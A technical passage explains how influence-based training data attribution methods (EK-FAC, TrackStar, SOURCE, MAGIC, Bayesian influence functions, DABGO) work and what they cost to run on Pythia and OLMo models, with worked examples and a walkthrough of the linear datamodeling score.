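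A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so its full curvature matrix has 36 entries, while the factors $A$ and $S$ have nine and four. In a larger layer, with 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the full matrix has about 1.1 trillion entries, while the two factors have about 4.5 million in total.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong, and the eigenvalue correction (the "E" in EK-FAC) repairs part of the damage. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ but measures the curvature along each of them afresh:

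$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx Q\Lambda Q^{\top},\qquad \Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\big[(Q^{\top}(a\otimes g))_i^2\big]$$

Here $Q$ holds the eigenvectors, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one entry per weight.

In a simple example, a layer has two inputs and one output. Half the tokens have inputs $(2,0)$ and an output gradient of 1 or −1, and the other half have inputs $(0,1)$ and an output gradient of 3 or −3. The true curvatures of the two weights are 2 and 4.5. K-FAC multiplies the average squared inputs, 2 and 0.5, by the average squared gradient, 5, to get 10 and 2.5. This reverses which direction is steeper and makes influence through the first weight five times too small. EK-FAC measures the correct curvatures, 2 and 4.5, but only because the eigenvectors were already right, which they generally are not in a real network.

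Transformers such as Pythia and OLMo need one more adjustment, because the gradient for a sequence is a sum over tokens that are not independent. Grosse and colleagues estimate $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then measure $\Lambda$ with the full summed gradients. Damping is easy to include because it adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue.

Scoring a corpus takes three steps:

1. Estimate the factors and eigenvalues on a sample of training text, once per model.
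2. For each query, compute $v_q=(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla q$, where $\hat G$ is the approximate Hessian.
3. Compute the gradient of each candidate text and take its dot product with $v_q$.

The method stores one checkpoint, along with the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For the 512-by-2,048 layer, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues together contain 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. The method recomputes the candidates' gradients on each pass over the corpus instead of storing them. Because these gradients do not depend on the query, one pass can serve many queries if the $v_q$ fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of $v_q$ to a rank-32 matrix, with negligible error in the scores.

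The approximation treats each layer separately, so each influence score is a sum of contributions from individual layers. The score can also be split by training token, which helps to find the relevant phrase in a long sequence. A token's gradient also carries information from the text around it, so its share of the score is not the effect of deleting that token.

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and held all other parameters fixed. These layers contain most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier work located factual knowledge there. But a text that mainly taught the model which earlier words to attend to would receive too low a score.

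### TrackStar: gradients small enough to keep

EK-FAC has to compute the candidates' gradients again for each new set of queries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to search a whole pretraining corpus for thousands of queries, so they shrank each gradient enough to store it. Their method, TrackStar, turns the gradient of any text $z$, whether a training example or a query, into a short vector:

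$$u(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z;\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \mathrm{score}(x,q)=\frac{u(x)\cdot u(q)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert u(q)\rVert}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ is the optimiser-state correction. $V$ holds a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which optimisers such as Adam and Adafactor already keep during training. Without the correction, a few parameters that have unusually large gradients on almost all text would dominate every dot product. The correction is a crude approximation to the Hessian, with one curvature value per parameter. It has to come before compression because compression mixes the parameters together.

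$P$ is a random projection, a matrix of random numbers that compresses the billions of entries in a gradient to 65,536. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, so texts with similar gradients get similar short vectors. A single matrix of this size would be enormous, so Chang and colleagues multiply each block of the gradient by a small random matrix on each side. After one pass over the corpus to compute and store the short vectors, each query requires only computing its own gradient, projecting it, and comparing the result with the stored vectors.

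TrackStar replaces the Hessian with $R$, the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients, which measures how strongly each pair of gradient entries varies together across texts. It multiplies both gradient vectors by $R^{-1/2}$ so that their dot product contains $R^{-1}$, as the influence formula requires. TrackStar also divides $R$ into blocks to make the calculation feasible.

An $R$ estimated from training text alone left a problem. The top results tended to imitate the wording of the question template, whatever the fact in question. Chang and colleagues responded by mixing in a second matrix, computed from the queries:

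$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$, unrelated to damping, was 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the corpus. At these values, components shared by all the queries have little effect on the scores, so for "The capital of Burkina Faso is" the search gives more weight to what distinguishes Burkina Faso from other countries. As a side effect, a training text's score for one query depends on which other queries are in the set.

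Finally, dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps texts with huge gradients from ranking highly for every output. But two texts whose vectors point in the same direction then receive the same score, even if one moved the model ten times as far. A TrackStar score can therefore rank texts but does not estimate the size of a leave-one-out effect.

TrackStar includes all parameters except the token embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. Chang and colleagues applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its full corpus of 160 billion tokens, without first narrowing the candidates by keyword.

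### SOURCE: training in segments

EK-FAC and TrackStar both look at one checkpoint and treat it as if the order of the data had made no difference. Unrolling drops that assumption. Suppose that the optimiser averages over batches of $B$ examples and used $x$ at step $t$. Without $x$, the parameters after that step would differ by $\tfrac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)$. Every later step $k$ then multiplies the difference by $J_k=I-\eta_kH_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of that step's batch. At the end of a run of $T$ steps, the difference is approximately

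$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+2}J_{t+1}\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)$$

The numbers 1, 2 and 6 illustrate the difference this makes. This time, the model is trained on each number once, in that order, starting from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step moves the estimate halfway to the current number, so it goes from 0 to 0.5, then 1.25, then 3.625. The query is the estimate itself, and removing an example means skipping its step.

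| Example removed | True change in the estimate | TracIn | Influence formula at the end | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.5 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.375 | −0.75 | +0.542 | −0.375 |
| 6 | −2.375 | −2.375 | −0.792 | −2.375 |

TracIn counts each number's full push, although later steps erased three quarters of the first push and half of the second. The influence formula gets two signs wrong because it is derived for a minimum of the loss, where removing a low number would raise the estimate. This run started below all three numbers, so each of them pulled the estimate up. Unrolling is exact here because the loss is quadratic and each number appears once. In a neural network, its linear approximation would introduce some error.

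Unrolling a large model directly needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, replaced the individual steps with a few segments. Their method, SOURCE, treats the average Hessian $H_j$ and the average gradient $g_j(x)$ of an example as constant within segment $j$, and uses the segment's average learning rate $\eta_j$. It also treats the random variation in gradients and Hessians at different steps as independent. If segment $j$ has $K_j$ steps, the long product of matrices collapses into a matrix exponential:

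$$S_j=e^{-\eta_jK_jH_j},\qquad r_j(x)=\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\eta_jK_jH_j}\big)H_j^{-1}g_j(x)$$

The vector $r_j$ is the change that the example causes within the segment, and $S_j$ is the fraction of an earlier change that survives it. With $L$ segments, the score is

$$\nabla q(\theta_T)^{\top}\sum_{j=1}^{L}S_L\cdots S_{j+1}\,r_j(x)$$

$S_j$ is close to zero in directions of high curvature, where later training quickly undoes earlier changes, and close to one where the loss is nearly flat.

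SOURCE also relates damping to the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of steps $K$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the formula for $r_j$ multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$, while the undamped influence formula multiplies it by $1/\sigma$. Bae and colleagues observe that the first factor behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. For a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.1.

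| Curvature | Undamped influence | SOURCE, one segment | Damped influence, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

A training run of limited length can move the parameters only a limited distance in a flat direction, and damping imposes roughly the same limit. Damped influence therefore approximates SOURCE with a single segment, and shorter runs need more damping.

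A researcher saves several checkpoints (six in the experiments of Bae and colleagues), groups them into segments and fits EK-FAC at each checkpoint. The method doesn't require a record of when the model used an example, because it averages over the possible positions within a segment. This averaging loses some detail on Pythia, where the exact step is public.

SOURCE suits models trained in stages, since each stage can be a segment with its own data. For an Olmo 3 model, it could estimate how much of a web page's effect from the main training stage remained after midtraining. In principle, it could also handle OLMo 2's averaged parameters, because the derivative of an average is the average of the separate runs' derivatives.

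### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly, without segments or an approximate Hessian. It multiplies each training example's loss by a weight $w_i$, normally 1. With the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, the query's loss after training is a function of these weights, and its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is the influence of example $i$. A positive derivative means that more weight raises the query's loss, so the sign has to be reversed to match the convention used here.

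The calculation runs backwards through training:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state.
2. Restore the state and the batch from the step before.
3. Work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query through this step.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step, and repeat from the second point until the start of training.

In the example with three numbers, the gradient of the estimate is 1 at the end and halves with every step back, to 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying these gradients by the pushes of 2.375, 0.75 and 0.5 gives the right column of the table above.

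The state includes everything the optimiser keeps between steps, so the derivative covers Adam as well as plain gradient descent. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such derivative can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The derivative is exact, but the prediction is a linear approximation that gets worse as the subset grows.

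The backward pass needs every state in reverse order, and a long run has too many to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and recomputes the others by retraining from the nearest earlier saved state. Saving every other state, for instance, halves the storage and requires half a training run of extra steps. REPLAY applies this idea recursively, so the number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This works only if training is replayable, meaning that repeating a step from the same state produces the same result. The data order and every other random choice must be fixed, or the backward pass would differentiate through a different run from the original.

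MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect on the query. Ordinary training is often not smooth in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through standard training routines were often infinite, and they had to modify the routines to get useful derivatives. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the attribution is valid depends on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the data from those early steps.

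With the randomness fixed, MAGIC estimates how this particular model would have differed if one example had carried no weight and the rest of the run had stayed the same. This estimate is more relevant to why one model wrote "Ouagadougou" than an average over random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds gives the average effect, but that the effect on one model can't be recovered from an average. The main practical limitation is that each query needs its own backward pass through training.

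### The Bayesian influence function

Instead of calculating the Hessian, a researcher can move the parameters many times and record the losses. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample parameters $\theta$ around the trained ones, $\theta^s$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i;\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big)$$

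The first term favours parameters that fit the training data, and the second, with strength $\gamma$, keeps the samples close to the trained model. With the sign reversed from theirs, the score is a covariance:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(x,q)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(x;\theta),\,q(\theta)\big)$$

It is positive if the random changes that make the model worse at $x$ also tend to make it worse at the query.

Near a minimum, this agrees with the influence formula. Both losses are then almost linear in $\theta$, so their covariance is approximately $\nabla q^{\top}C\,\nabla\ell$, where $C$ is the covariance of the sampled parameters. For a quadratic loss, $C$ is $(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, so sampling in effect inverts a damped Hessian without forming it explicitly. Outside this case, the covariance also reflects features of the loss's shape that the Hessian doesn't capture, and it remains defined where the Hessian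 has no inverse. Lee and colleagues could therefore use it at intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training.

To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues take ordinary gradient steps on small batches, add random noise to each step and pull the parameters gently back towards $\theta^s$. At every draw, they compute the losses of all candidate texts and all queries. The method needs to store only these losses, and it doesn't compute a separate gradient for each candidate. Because the losses are computed for each token, the same samples also give the influence of every training token on every query token. On Pythia-2.8B, with text from the Pile, the most strongly linked pairs of tokens included "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

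The method covers all parts of the network, but it must run every candidate through the model at every draw, so it suits small sets of candidates better than a whole corpus. Its accuracy depends on the sampler, and the usual guarantees for such samplers may not hold in neural networks. The definition also includes the values of $\gamma$ and a setting that scales the loss, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose them.

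### DABGO: training on the output

Reverse approaches update the model using the output, then look for the training texts that are most affected. They rely on the mirrored influence hypothesis, which holds that the effect of a training text on an output can be estimated from the effect of the output on the training text. The influence formula gives some support for this hypothesis, because the Hessian is symmetric and exchanging $x$ and the query therefore leaves the score unchanged.

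Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call their version DABGO. They take a sentence that the model has written and make two altered copies of the model. Ten steps of gradient descent on the sentence make one copy more likely to write it, and ten steps of gradient ascent make the other less likely to. Each step is divided by an estimate of every parameter's importance to the training data (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix), which protects what the model has learned elsewhere. The score of a training text is the difference between its losses under the two copies:

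$$\big|\,\ell(x;\theta_-)-\ell(x;\theta_+)\,\big|$$

where $\theta_-$ are the parameters after descent and $\theta_+$ those after ascent.

DABGO scores training texts without computing a gradient for each one, and it stores only the two model copies and the importance estimates. But each new output requires two new copies and another pass over all candidate texts. The symmetry argument also requires the full inverse Hessian and one very small step, while DABGO uses a diagonal matrix and ten steps.

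The DABGO score is an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish texts that made the sentence more likely from texts that made it less likely. To first order, $\ell(x;\theta_+)-\ell(x;\theta_-)$ is positive for helpful texts, so the score would distinguish them if it kept its sign, as the other methods do. Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO not on Pythia or OLMo but on two small GPT-2-style models that they trained themselves, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts.

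### Open tools for Pythia and OLMo

Kronfluence is an open implementation of K-FAC and EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues ran their own experiments on Anthropic's models, and Kronfluence's main contribution is to let outsiders run the same method on any public checkpoint of suitable size. In tests by Quirke and colleagues, it completed an EK-FAC attribution on one machine with eight processors for a 14-billion-parameter model, which is larger than both OLMo 2 13B and the biggest Pythia model.

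Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues at EleutherAI, contains the first open implementations of TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. A user can store compressed gradients for later queries, or score the corpus against a fixed set of queries as it streams and keep only the scores. Bergson's trainer is deterministic, as MAGIC requires, and can remove an example by setting its loss to zero without changing the rest of the batch.

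| Method | What it needs from training | Open implementation |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and learning rates | dattri-LLM |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | Kronfluence, Bergson, dattri-LLM |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint and the optimiser's squared-gradient averages | Bergson |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints and learning rates | Bergson |
| MAGIC | A run that can be replayed step by step | Bergson |

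Bergson also extends attribution to behaviour that has no single correct text, such as a harmful tone. The user generates several responses to a prompt and has another model rate them. The ratings have no gradient, so the query is a differentiable loss that favours the responses rated above average.

Quirke and colleagues measured the speed of MAGIC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and cosine similarity on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and of gradient collection on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The MAGIC run covered fine-tuning, and the gradient collection used text from another model's pretraining corpus, so neither traced a Pythia model's answers back to the Pile. Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows, but consider stored gradients better for large numbers of queries.

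The library dattri-LLM, by Liu and colleagues, can record each example's gradient during training. The user wraps the command that starts training in a few lines of code and leaves the training program unchanged. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with Ai2's OLMo training code. The library cannot recover gradients from Ai2's past runs, but a laboratory that trains its own small OLMo model can save each text's gradient at the steps where the model trains on that text. TracIn's original formula requires these gradients, and public checkpoints give only approximations of them.

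## The cost of tracing at billions of parameters

Most attribution methods run comfortably on one machine if the training set is small, but a pretraining corpus is not small. For Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, even the raw ingredients of the influence formula are too big to keep:

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 143,000 steps × 1,024 | 146 million |
| Training tokens | 146 million × 2,048 | 300 billion |
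| One gradient in 16-bit numbers | 12 billion × 2 bytes | 24 gigabytes |
| Gradients of all sequences | 146 million × 24 gigabytes | 3.5 exabytes |
| Full Hessian | 12 billion × 12 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ entries |

Storing the Hessian in 16-bit numbers would take another 288 exabytes (288 million terabytes), about 80 times as much as all the gradients together.

### Computation, storage, reading and checking

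A method that stores nothing still has to compute the gradient of every sequence once. A common rule of thumb is that this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training does the same calculation on the same tokens, so one gradient pass over the corpus takes about as much computation as training did. The times below assume a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H200 achieves in practice. The times for Olmo 3 cover only the main training stage.

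| Model | Operations for one pass | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| Pythia-1B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 52 days |
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 20 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 84 years |

The work is easy to split among processors because each sequence's gradient can be computed independently. With 64 processors, the pass for Pythia-12B would take about ten days. Methods that use several checkpoints need a pass for each one, so SOURCE with six checkpoints needs six. Developers can avoid the separate pass by recording gradients during training. Quirke and colleagues report that this slows training by about 17%. Outsiders who start from a finished model can't do this.

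Storage matters because researchers usually run more than one batch of queries. EK-FAC keeps no training gradients, so it repeats its pass over the training data for each new batch. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared it with LoGRA, which stores projected gradients much as TrackStar does. They used GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, and a training set of 233,000 sequences. EK-FAC stored 2.1 GiB and took 20 hours to score 487 queries. LoGRA took 211 seconds, but its index took up 575 GiB.

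Even with enough disks to store the gradients, reading them is slow. In a timing test on GPT2-small, LoGRA spent 96% of its time loading gradients, and it has to reload the whole index for each new batch of queries. On Olmo 3 7B, it processed about 2.1 GiB per second. At that speed, reading 3.5 exabytes would take about 50 years per batch.

Checking whether the scores are right also takes compute. The usual check is to train new models on random subsets of the data and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the effects attribution predicts for these subsets and the effects measured by retraining. Li and colleagues trained 500 copies of GPT2-small for this. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, used 256 subsets at each of four model sizes, up to 1.38 billion parameters. If each subset held half the data, 256 runs of Pythia-12B would take as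 much compute as training it on the full data 128 times.

Chang and colleagues call such checks intractable for full-scale pretraining. They instead used the tail-patch test, which takes one extra training step on a retrieved text and measures how much the answer's probability rises. Computing budgets limit what researchers can check even on small models. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, used a single seed for training and attribution because of their limited computing budget. Most of the shortcuts below reduce the computation or storage needed for the scores, but they don't reduce the computation needed for retraining.

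### Compressed gradients: TrackStar and LoRIF

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 5,415 facts through the whole corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. Their index stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million texts and took up 87 terabytes. The same compression would reduce Pythia-12B's gradients from 3.5 exabytes to about 38 terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

A program has to compute each gradient before compressing it, so projection does not save computation. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on its corpus twice, so by the six-operations rule the search took at least half as much computation as the training. Projection also loses detail. Results for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters had almost stopped improving at 65,536 dimensions, but results for the largest model were still improving when Chang and colleagues reached their memory limit. They suspect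 that facts about many people and places are especially hard to compress. If so, projection would work less well for questions like the one about Ouagadougou.

LoRIF compresses the gradients a second time. After projection, the gradient of each layer is a small matrix, and LoRIF stores only a column and a row whose product approximates it. The largest layers of Olmo 3 7B have up to 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, or 45 million weights. Projecting both sides by a factor of 16 leaves a 688 by 256 matrix with 176,128 entries, while the column and row have 944 in total. The curvature matrix of this projected layer would have 31 billion entries, so LoRIF keeps only its 256 strongest directions.

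Li and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning data. They used 2.2 million examples of at most 1,024 tokens for Olmo 3 7B, and 3.8 million examples of at most 512 tokens for Apertus-70B, another open model. The Olmo runs used one H200 GPU and the Apertus runs used two.

| Model and method | Index | Time to build | Time per 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 68 hours | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
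| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF, same projection | 81 GiB | 68 hours | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF, finer projection | 647 GiB | 72 hours | 470 seconds | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 180 hours | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, finer projection | 334 GiB | 186 hours | 223 seconds | 0.26% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, finest projection | 1,335 GiB | 200 hours | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

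The product of one column and one row approximates most gradients poorly. On Olmo 3 7B, it captures 31% of the squared size of the projected gradients in the MLP layers and 39% in the attention layers. On GPT2-small, this approximation cut storage from 2,298 to 17 GiB but lowered the LDS from 0.35 to 0.21. It helps only because the space it saves can be used for a finer projection, which in both large models more than made up for the lost accuracy.

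LoRIF reduces the amount of data to store and read, but not the computation. Building the index for Olmo's fine-tuning data took almost three days with each method Li and colleagues used. The main pretraining stage of the same model has at least 2,600 times as many tokens, so building its index would take the 20 years given in the table above. If the pretraining corpus were split into 1,024-token pieces, the smallest Olmo index would grow from 81 GiB to about 230 terabytes, and reading it once would take about a day.

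Other published measurements involve larger models or different methods but much less text. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four H200s, and report running 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library on average. Each run covered 512 sequences of 512 tokens. Quirke and colleagues report timings for Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, using up to 16 A100s, an older Nvidia processor, and only 10 million tokens, one thirty-thousandth of what a Pythia model trains on.

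Storing each layer's inputs and output gradients loses no information, because the full gradient can be computed exactly from them. But this saves less space as sequences get longer. In the 45-million-weight layer above, a sequence of 2,048 tokens would need 31 million numbers.

STRIDE, the method of Dagli and colleagues, avoids parameter gradients of this kind. It learns small corrections to the model's internal activations that approximate the effect of training on random subsets of the data. It then looks for a short list of texts that would explain how these corrections change the answer. With the 1.38-billion-parameter model, this took 9.9 hours on one H100, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA. But STRIDE assumes that the effects of texts add up and that only a few texts matter for any one answer. The second assumption fails if, for example, a model learned from thousands of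 weak examples that a city's name follows "The capital of".

### Fewer parameters

Grosse and colleagues, using EK-FAC, computed influence through only some of the layers. This reduces storage roughly in proportion, but it leaves out any effect a training text had on the other layers.

Adapters reduce the size of the gradients further. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices that a developer adds to a layer and trains while the original weights stay fixed. For the Olmo layer with 45 million weights, an adapter of rank 32 has about 480,000 weights, so its gradients are 93 times smaller. Quirke and colleagues used adapters of this rank to run MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model over 130 million tokens of fine-tuning text. But the scores cover only what the model learned through the adapter. Because the adapter is added after pretraining, this method cannot be used to trace outputs to pretraining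 data such as the Pile or Dolma 3.

### A limited stretch of training

MAGIC needs the most computing resources of any method when applied to a whole pretraining run. Each saved state of Pythia-12B, including its optimiser's averages, would take about 144 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Bergson includes a version of MAGIC that avoids most of the recomputation by storing a number of states that grows with the square root of the number of steps. For 143,000 steps, that is roughly 380 states, or 54 terabytes. Because each query needs its own backward pass, a thousand queries would take more computation than a thousand training runs.

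The calculation can also fail numerically. *MathaMAGICal* tried it on a model with 86 million parameters that was learning arithmetic over 30,518 steps. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, this compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, too large for a 32-bit number, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient made the scores finite, but they hardly correlated with the results of retraining.

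Short windows worked much better. With a 152-million-parameter model, the scores for four windows of 100 steps had a median LDS of at least 0.86. Checking the scores also took little compute, because each retraining run covered only the window's 100 steps. Each window covered 13 million tokens, less than half a percent of the 3 billion in the full run. The windows started from saved checkpoints and continued on new text with a larger batch, so they were not segments of the full run. Their scores therefore describe how the new text changed the model after the checkpoint, not the effect of earlier training text. The same project lacked the resources to run TrackStar or SOURCE, although its models were about a hundred times smaller than Pythia-12B.

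### Smaller proxy models

A researcher can also compute the scores on a small model and assume that they hold for a large one. Pythia suits this approach because its models of every size trained on the same batches. A gradient pass with Pythia-70M takes about 1/170 of the compute of a pass with Pythia-12B. Like a short window, a small model also reduces the compute needed to check the scores by retraining, in this case by the same factor.

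In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, to test whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss on some test also gave a large model a low loss. A small proxy model with 57 million parameters predicted between 89% and 99% of the variation in the loss of a 760-million-parameter model on five of six tests, though training it took 175 times less computation. On the sixth, a reading comprehension test called SQuAD, it predicted 65%. A proxy's loss could be informative even on tests where its answers were no better than guesses.

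The smallest proxy, which has 40 million parameters and uses 370 times less computation, did worse on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. TriviaQA is the test closest to asking for the capital of Burkina Faso, so very small proxies look least reliable for factual recall.

These experiments swapped entire datasets, which has a far larger effect than removing one text. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to single examples only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, using scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS from 0.21 to 0.19. That loss is small, but the LDS was already low, and the result may not carry over to language. Chang and colleagues found that as the model gets larger, the texts TrackStar ranks highest state the fact being traced more often. The texts ranked highest using a small Pythia model would then differ from those that influence Pythia-12B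 most, even though both models trained on the same data.

### Fewer candidate texts

The way to search 146 million sequences with the least computation is to skip most of them. A keyword search can quickly pick 10,000 candidates, and computing their gradients with Pythia-12B takes about an hour on one processor. But the keyword search doesn't take the model into account. For the sentence about Ouagadougou, it would keep the encyclopaedia entry and the news reports from Burkina Faso, and discard the sentences about other capitals. If the model learned from those discarded sentences that a city's name comes next, the later steps would miss their influence.

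Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is serious. In the tail-patch test, the texts ranked highest by the keyword method BM25 raised the probability of the correct answer less than half as much as those ranked highest by TrackStar. A filter can still help. In Dagli and colleagues' experiments with the 1.38-billion-parameter model, scores based only on word overlap reached an LDS of 0.09, compared with 0.11 for LoGRA. A filter is a sensible start for a question such as which encyclopaedia article a wrong date came from, but it can't show that no other text mattered.

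Sampling avoids a bias towards matching words. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that sampled about 5.68 million of the roughly 1.26 billion documents in Dolma 3, across 576 categories of topic and format. The study then combined the influence scores into one number per category. If the documents were no longer than 1,024 tokens, a gradient pass over this sample would take about a week on one H200.

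The sample is 0.45% of the documents, so a document that occurs once has, on average, a 99.55% chance of being missing. With 100 copies in the corpus, the chance of sampling at least one is still only 36%, and it takes about 150 copies to raise it to about 50%. A researcher who wants the source of one sentence will almost certainly not find it this way, and documents outside the sample may score higher than the best one in it. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, since they scored only part of their base corpus and may have missed data that would change their results.

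The sample is, however, large enough to compare category averages, such as those for literature and technical documentation, which is what the study did. It has about 9,900 documents per category, so the standard error of a category's average is about 1% of the standard deviation of its individual scores. The estimate is less reliable if a handful of documents account for most of a category's influence. If only one document in 100,000 mattered, a category's sample would contain none of them nine times out of ten, and the average would look stable but omit the documents responsible for most of the influence.

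### Who can afford which questions

Anyone with access to one large processor can rank a few thousand candidate texts by their influence on one answer from a model the size of Pythia-12B. A university group with one or two H200s can index all the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 7B in three days, or that of Apertus-70B in about eight, and then answer a thousand queries in minutes. It can also compare categories of pretraining text from a sample, or search the whole Pile with one of the smallest Pythia models. It can check its results for models of that size by retraining them. For instance, training the smallest Olmicro model a hundred times on half the data would take about 50 days on one machine with eight processors.

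A full search of the Pile with Pythia-12B needs about 15,000 processor-hours and 40 terabytes of disk, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. A comparable search for Olmo 3 7B would occupy a thousand processors for a week, so it is realistic only for organisations that could train such a model themselves. Either search would produce a ranking based on compressed gradients from one checkpoint.

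It is currently too expensive for anyone to confirm such a ranking by retraining Pythia-12B without each of the top texts in turn. But if the model used a text in one of the last thousand steps, a researcher can restart from the checkpoint before that step and repeat the rest of the run twice, once with the text and once without. Each repetition takes about four processor-days. Both repetitions must be exactly reproducible, or rounding errors could hide the effect of a single sequence. For a text from early in training, the same comparison requires repeating almost the whole run.

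## How well influence scores predict retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests an attribution method by retraining the model on random subsets of the training data, because removing one example usually changes a model too little to measure. The sum of the scores of the examples in each subset is used to predict how well the retrained model will do on a query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results, averaged over many queries, so it measures only how well the predictions rank the subsets.

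Suppose an influence method scores four texts for the answer "Ouagadougou". It gives 5 to an encyclopaedia entry (A), 3 to a news report (B), 1 to a text about other capitals (C) and −2 to a travel blog (D). The four texts form six possible pairs, and the table gives invented results of retraining on each pair.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Measured rank |
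|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | −1.3 | 3 |
| B, C | 4 | 3 | −2.1 | 5 |
| A, D | 3 | 4 | −1.2 | 2 |
| B, D | 1 | 5 | −1.9 | 4 |
| C, D | −1 | 6 | −3.0 | 6 |

With $M$ subsets and a difference of $d_m$ between the two ranks of subset $m$, the correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 10}{6\times 35}\approx 0.71$$

A perfect ranking would have an LDS of 1, and a random one about 0. The method falls short of 1 because its influence score for the travel blog was too low. Replacing C with D raised the probability of the answer in both cases where the scores predicted a fall. Multiplying every influence score by a hundred would leave the LDS unchanged, so even an LDS of 1 doesn't show that a method predicts the size of an effect correctly.

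### When effects do not add up

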